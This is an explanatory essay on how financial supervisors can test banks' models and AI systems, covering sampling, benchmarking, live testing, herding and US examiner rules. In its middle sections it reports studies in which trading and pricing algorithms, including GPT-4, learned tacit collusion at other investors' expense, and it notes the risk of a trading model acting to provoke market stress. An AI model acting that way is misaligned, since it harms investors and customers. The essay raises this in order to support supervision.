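Examiners should choose which loan files they read, because a bank that picks the sample can leave out awkward cases. They first ask for a list of all decisions and check its total against the bank's accounts, then pick some files at random and others from groups where problems are likely, such as overrides.

Suppose an examiner reads 60 of the bank's 5,000 refusals and finds six where the reason on the notice does not match the logged decision. The error rate in the sample is 10%, but with so few files the true rate could be from about 4% to 20%, or 200 to 1,000 customers. That range is too wide to work out compensation, but it is enough to justify requiring the bank to check the rest.

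Interviews work best when the examiner asks staff to carry out a task. A reviewer can decide a borderline case while the examiner watches, and a developer can try to reproduce a past decision. General questions mostly establish which technology a bank uses, and the answers are still the bank's own account. For example, Anand and colleagues report that US regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they use AI agents in cyber defence.

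When examiners lack the time or expertise to check a model, they can bring in an outside expert. In the UK, the FCA and the PRA can require a "skilled person" report under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. The regulator sets the questions, the expert answers them, and the firm pays. The expert could check every branch of a tree-based credit model, which an examiner on a two-week visit probably could not. But reviewers who hope for more work from banks have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator may prefer to use its legal power to appoint the expert itself.

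### Incident reports

Incident reports take little effort from supervisors and can reveal faults that no test covered. Under DORA, the EU law on technology risk, a financial firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks have 36 hours to report serious computer-security incidents.

These rules mainly target outages and cyberattacks, which people notice quickly. A model that gives wrong answers may go unreported for weeks because everything appears to work, as happened at Equifax. A supervisor could also ask firms to report wrong outputs that affect more than a set number of customers, and then look for patterns. If five banks report odd scores in the same week and all buy from one vendor, the supervisor may find the cause before any of the banks does.

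### Running test cases through a live model

A supervisor can learn how a model treats unusual cases by writing some. For the loan model, an examiner might prepare 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so a single pair with different estimates proves that age affects the result. Even if the estimates match in every pair, the model might still penalise older applicants through something related to age, such as the length of their credit record, so the examiner also needs applications in which other details vary with age as they do in life. With a language model, the examiner has to run each case many times because the output can vary for the same input.

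The main difficulty is testing the same version that customers use. If a bank runs the test cases on a copy, the examiner should check that the copy reproduces some of the previous day's real decisions. Running them on the live system gives stronger evidence but can leave fake customers in the bank's accounts or set off fraud alerts.

Supervisors can also test a firm without asking it for information, by posing as customers. In 2013 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, published the results of 231 visits by mystery shoppers who asked six large firms for investment advice. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of cases, and in another 15% they did not gather enough information to know whether their advice was suitable. The shoppers saw what customers see, which a review of training manuals would have missed. The same approach works well for chatbots and costs far less,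 since one examiner could hold hundreds of conversations in a week. It is harder to use for lending, because lenders check an applicant's identity and credit file.

### How portfolio benchmarking works

In portfolio benchmarking, every bank's model rates the same exposures and the supervisor compares the results. This shows whether one bank's estimates are unusual, which a test at that bank alone cannot do. Regulators developed the method for models that calculate capital, because the usual check of comparing estimates with actual defaults often fails for them. Large companies, banks and governments default so rarely that a bank may wait decades to learn whether its estimates were right.

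The supervisor draws up a list of borrowers that many banks lend to, or invents a portfolio. Each bank returns its model's estimates of the chance that each borrower will default and the share of the loan the bank would lose if it did. The supervisor calculates the median for each borrower, finds the banks whose estimates are far from it, and asks them why. In this invented example, five banks estimate the chance that each of four companies will default.

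| Company | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 | Bank 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| B | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| C | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| D | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 4.0% |

All five banks rank the four companies in the same order, so a test of ranking power would find nothing wrong. But Bank 4's estimates are about half the median. If it has lent £1 billion, split equally among the four companies, and would lose 60% of the loan on each default, its expected loss is £5.9 million, compared with £11.3 million using the median estimates.

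Real exercises have found a similar pattern. In July 2013 the Basel Committee published *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book*, for which 32 large international banks rated a common set of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. The committee also calculated how much each bank's capital ratio would change if it used the median risk weights, assuming each started with a ratio of 10%. The change was less than 1 percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, but as much as 2 percentage points in either direction for some outliers.

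A difference of two percentage points in a bank's capital ratio is large. A bank with £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets reports a ratio of 10%. For the ratio to fall to 8%, its risk-weighted assets would have to rise to £125 billion, so its own models would be leaving out a fifth of the risk that its peers measure.

Comparing banks' published totals would be much less informative, because banks own different things. The Basel Committee found that differences in the riskiness of banks' assets explained up to three-quarters of the variation in their risk weights. The European Banking Authority (EBA), in a separate February 2013 review of 89 banks, attributed about half of the variation to the mix of assets and to whether banks used their own models or the regulator's standard method. The other half came from the estimates in banks' own models, which reflect both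 their customers and their practices, and only a common portfolio can separate those two influences.

The EU has since made benchmarking routine. Banks that calculate capital with their own models submit results for common portfolios every year. The EBA compares the results, and national supervisors investigate outliers.

An outlier may still be right, because Bank 4 might know company D's managers well or hold better collateral. The median could also be wrong. Five banks that trained their models on data from the same calm decade would all underestimate a recession. Because benchmarking measures agreement, a bank can avoid questions by moving closer to the median without improving its model. Under the EU directive behind the exercise, supervisors' corrections must not push banks towards preferred methods or cause herd behaviour.

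### Could benchmarking cover loan approvals and language models?

Consumer lending looks like a good candidate. A supervisor could send 1,000 anonymised credit files from five years ago to every large lender and ask which applicants its current model would accept. Unlike the Basel Committee, the supervisor would already know how many of these people repaid, so it could compare each model's decisions with actual repayments as well as with the other models' decisions.

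Several things complicate the comparison. Lenders use different inputs, and a bank that relies on its own current-account data could not properly score someone who doesn't bank there. Some models may have learned from the same five-year-old loans used in the test, which would make them look better than they are. The files would also omit people every lender had refused. A lender may approve fewer people simply because it wants less risk, so the supervisor should compare estimates of default before it compares approvals.

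The exercise would show how many applicants are refused by every lender, which no lender can see alone. Suppose five lenders each refuse 30% of applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, all five would refuse only 0.24% of applicants (0.3⁵), or about two in 1,000. If they all bought the same score and used the same cut-off, all five would refuse the same 300 in 1,000. The real figure should fall between these, since some people are bad risks. If all five refuse 150 people, and most of those people went on to repay other debts, the lenders probably share a mistake. Each lender could still pass its own examination, even though those 150 people could not borrow from any of them.

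Language models are harder to compare because they do different jobs at different banks. Complaint handling is similar enough across banks for a supervisor to try a common test. It could write 500 complaints, have each bank's system process each one five times, and mark all the replies with one scheme. To test agents, each bank would need a test environment with invented accounts, and the supervisor would compare the final balances instead of the text. The supervisor would have to change the cases every year and keep them secret until the test.

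A bank's results would reflect its whole system of prompts, tools and staff. This is useful to a supervisor, but it makes a poor score harder to diagnose. I know of no supervisor that has published such an exercise for either purpose, so a small trial with a few volunteer banks would be a sensible start.

### What supervisors are trying now

The FCA's AI Live Testing is the best-known programme for observing AI systems at work. It takes firms that have a mature prototype and want to try it in a controlled market setting shortly before launch. Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, explains that the FCA looks at the whole AI system, which includes the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, its governance, the people involved, the evaluation methods, and the controls on inputs and outputs. Each firm goes through a discovery phase, a check of its testing framework, and then tests of the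 system itself. Looking at the whole system is close to what a supervisor needs, because many of the failures described earlier began outside the model.

The first group started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI*. Many of its projects dealt with retail customers, for example by helping them resolve debts. The FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight firms in April. The testing company Advai is again the technical partner. The new firms' projects include payments by AI agents, money laundering detection and credit score insights (Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*).

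The FCA's live testing programme has no formal results yet, but the FCA has promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (*AI Live Testing*, 2025). Even good results would be weak evidence about other firms, because the participants volunteered and the FCA is helping them succeed. The programme is also small, with about five to ten firms planned for each group (FCA, 2025). Some consultation respondents worried about data quality and the transparency of third-party models, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*.

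The FCA has already shared some lessons with other firms. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws these from live testing, supervisory work and contact with industry. The guidance concentrates on treatment of customers, accountability and operational resilience, and firms should expect closer scrutiny, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings in the use of AI that it detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, but the FCA has not announced 200 enforcement cases.

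The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is developing Project Noor in Hong Kong with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA to give supervisors their own software for checking models. BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that would combine explanation methods with risk analytics, so that supervisors can verify a model's transparency, assess its fairness and test its robustness. A supervisor could then choose the comparison group itself, which would make it harder for a firm to present only a flattering explanation. But the tool would have the same weaknesses as the methods it uses, and it would still need access to the bank's model. The project is ongoing and has no published results.

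In the United States, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released a playbook for state examiners on 16 September 2026. It contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. Pape notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these are small, so the playbook reaches many banks below the $30 billion guideline in the federal guidance on model risk. It also covers state-licensed non-bank firms, according to Targeted News Service, and these include many online lenders. But questions and documents mostly show how models are documented to behave. Examiners would learn more if they used the risk tiers to decide where to draw file samples and run test cases.

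In its November framework, the OCC tells federal examiners not to treat AI as a unique risk (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). That is reasonable for a single bank's lending, but it could lead examiners to overlook risks that arise only when many banks use similar systems.

### When similar models react alike

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied three days when many investment funds that traded by computer lost heavily, although the overall market moved little. They simulated a simple strategy of the kind these funds used. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.92% on 10 August. They could not see the funds' trades, so they inferred from prices that one or more large funds had sold quickly, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and made some of them sell too.

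A supervisor could not see the danger from any single firm's file. Suppose each of 40 banks has a model that sells £50 million of a bond when its price falls by 5%, and every £100 million of sales lowers the price by another 0.1%. One bank's sale lowers the price by 0.05%, which its supervisor would rightly ignore. If all 40 sell, the price falls by a further 2%, which may trigger other models set to sell after a total fall of 7%.

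Supervisors have some of the data they need to check whether trading algorithms sell at the same time. In the EU and the UK, reports of securities trades must identify any algorithm that made the investment decision or carried out the trade. An analyst can therefore see which algorithms sold together last month, but not whether they would do so in conditions that have not yet occurred.

A supervisor could check whether models tend to make the same trades by describing the same market shock to 20 firms and asking each to report what its model does. If each model were equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the others, 16 or more would sell in about 0.6% of such scenarios. A much higher figure would show that the models react alike. Selling together might be a sensible response to bad news, so the supervisor would also have to ask how much the models would sell and who would be left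 to buy.

### Trading algorithms that learn to avoid competing

Algorithms that learn by trial and error can also end up cooperating at other investors' expense. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed this in a simulation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The simulated market has a few informed traders who know what an asset is worth, "noise" traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore information about the asset's worth, and a market maker who sets the price.

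The informed traders use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score, Q, for every action a (how much to trade) in every situation s. After each trade it updates the score:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation]

Here α sets how quickly the trader learns, and ρ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The trader tries actions at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest score. Nobody tells the traders to cooperate, and they cannot communicate.

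To see what two traders could gain, suppose they know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110, and that the price rises by £1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| Each trader's purchase | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3,333 shares (competing) | £106.67 | £11,100 |
| 2,500 shares (holding back) | £105.00 | £12,500 |

Both earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. A trader who bought 3,750 shares while the other bought 2,500 would make about £14,100. Economists measure cooperation as the share of the possible gain that the traders achieve:

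(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (fully collusive profit − competitive profit)

A result of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. If each trader in the example made £12,200, the result would be about 0.8. Collusion harms other investors because they trade on worse terms and the price stays further from the share's real value of £110.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that their trading algorithms learned two different ways to earn more than they would under competition. In one, there is little random trading, so the algorithms can tell from the price whether one of them has traded too much. They learn to hold back as long as the price looks normal and to trade aggressively for a while when it does not, a punishment that makes trading too much unprofitable.

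When random trading is heavy, the price reveals too little for punishment to work, yet the traders still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. If a trader happens to lose money on a large order, it gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so it never discovers that the loss was bad luck. If it happens to make money, it keeps placing large orders and soon corrects the score. Over time the traders give up too many aggressive strategies. The bank's loan model had the same problem with refused applicants.

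A supervisor could test for collusion by making one algorithm trade aggressively in a simulation and seeing whether the others retaliate. This would catch the punishment strategy but miss the learning flaw, which involves no retaliation. Comparing order sizes and profits with a competitive benchmark could catch both, though nobody knows the benchmark precisely in a real market. Competition law doesn't help much, because it mainly targets agreements and these algorithms don't make any.

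The simulation does not show that real trading firms behave this way. Its algorithms are simple, its market has few informed traders, and training takes far longer than a real firm could afford to keep losing money. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software and found that, where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

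### Experiments with language-model traders

Language models are already trained, so they do not need a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt had a considerable effect on how high prices went, as they did on the results of the mortgage experiment described earlier. However, the models were acting as sellers of goods, not as traders.

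In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira instructed language models to trade in a simulated stock market as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The models kept to their instructions even when this lost them money, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that models with similar prompts may respond to news in similar ways. If many firms gave the same model nearly the same prompt, their trades could be closely correlated even if the firms had never been in contact.

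In a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee report more reassuring results. They repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models as the traders. Each trader receives an imperfect private signal about an asset and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own signals than human participants had, so they copied each other less. They could still herd when the researchers guided them to make the most profitable decision and that decision was to herd.

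These results are compatible. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader received a separate signal, which gave the models a reason to make different decisions. Banks that feed the same news to the same model would not have that protection against acting alike. A supervisor therefore needs to know which data and prompts firms share, as well as which models.

### Indicators of shared behaviour

The FSB proposed indicators for this kind of monitoring in its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report groups them by the weakness they are meant to detect: dependence on suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or governance. For suppliers, the important facts are how critical the service is, how concentrated its market is, and how easily firms could replace it. The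 report found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described similar risks in April 2025, in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. One was that a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much. Another was that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. To monitor these risks, the Bank planned to combine its survey of firms with information from supervisors, market contacts and a consortium of AI experts.

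Most of these indicators measure factors that could make banks' models behave alike, rather than whether they do. Two banks with the same supplier may react quite differently because their prompts and limits differ, and models from rival suppliers may react alike because they learned from much the same text. Supplier counts are easy to collect and help a supervisor decide where to look, but only trading data or running the same scenario at several banks can show how the models behave.

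### Skills, secrecy and sensitive data

Checking model behaviour takes skilled people. Suppose a supervisor has 20 model specialists, each of whom can examine ten models a year, and its banks have 1,000 highly material models. The specialists could examine each model only once every five years, and the bank might replace it twice in that time. US agencies are training their examiners. Tandem (2026) reports that the federal agencies' joint council offered several sessions on AI, and a source quoted by Independent Banker acknowledges that supervisors "are still learning". Supervisors can share specialists, hire outside experts or use AI themselves, but an AI tool that reads loan files needs testing as much as the bank's own systems do.

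Confidentiality limits how supervisors can use what they find. An examiner who discovers a fault in a vendor's model at one bank generally cannot tell another bank where the evidence came from. Benchmarking partly avoids this problem, because a supervisor can give each bank its own results and the group's anonymous median. If the comparison includes only three or four banks, though, the others might guess which one is the outlier.

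Direct checks also require sensitive data. In July 2026 the US banking agencies agreed on a coordinated approach to identifying highly sensitive material in examinations and on ways to collect and store less of it. They will notify a bank within 72 hours of a material data breach involving confidential supervisory information, according to the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026). Examiners can often work within these limits by running tests on the bank's premises and taking away only the results. Comparing banks is harder because somebody has to hold data from all of them in one place.

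### The US limits on supervisory criticism

US examiners may also be unable to insist on a remedy. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a rule on 27 August that restricts when they can send a bank a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal criticism that requires the bank to fix a problem. An examiner can issue one for an actual violation of a banking or related law. Otherwise, the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and have caused, or be reasonably likely to cause, material harm to the bank's financial condition. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also qualifies.

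For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on it or show it to the board. Examiners may not ask for a plan or even track whether the bank responded.

The agencies reason that examiners and banks should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. This has some merit. An examiner who spends a month on missing paperwork has less time to find out whether the loans are sound, and a bank with perfect documents can still have a bad model. The rule may also encourage direct testing, because evidence that a model underestimates losses by half supports an MRA better than a gap in the inventory does.

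But the rule also makes such evidence harder to get. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of capital doesn't log the inputs to its loan model. The extra losses on that portfolio might be $1.2 million, or 0.024% of its capital, which is too little to count as material. The examiner could observe that the logs are missing but could not require the bank to start keeping them, and without logs the examiner would find it much harder to discover whether the problem is larger. Under the rule, harm to customers counts only if it breaks a law or damages the bank.

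In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The rule does allow criticism before any loss occurs, since it covers harm that is reasonably likely under foreseeable conditions, and the OCC can still take any legally supportable enforcement action at any time. But examiners have to predict material financial harm from systems with almost no history of losses, and if an agent began making payments only last month, the first good evidence could be the loss itself.
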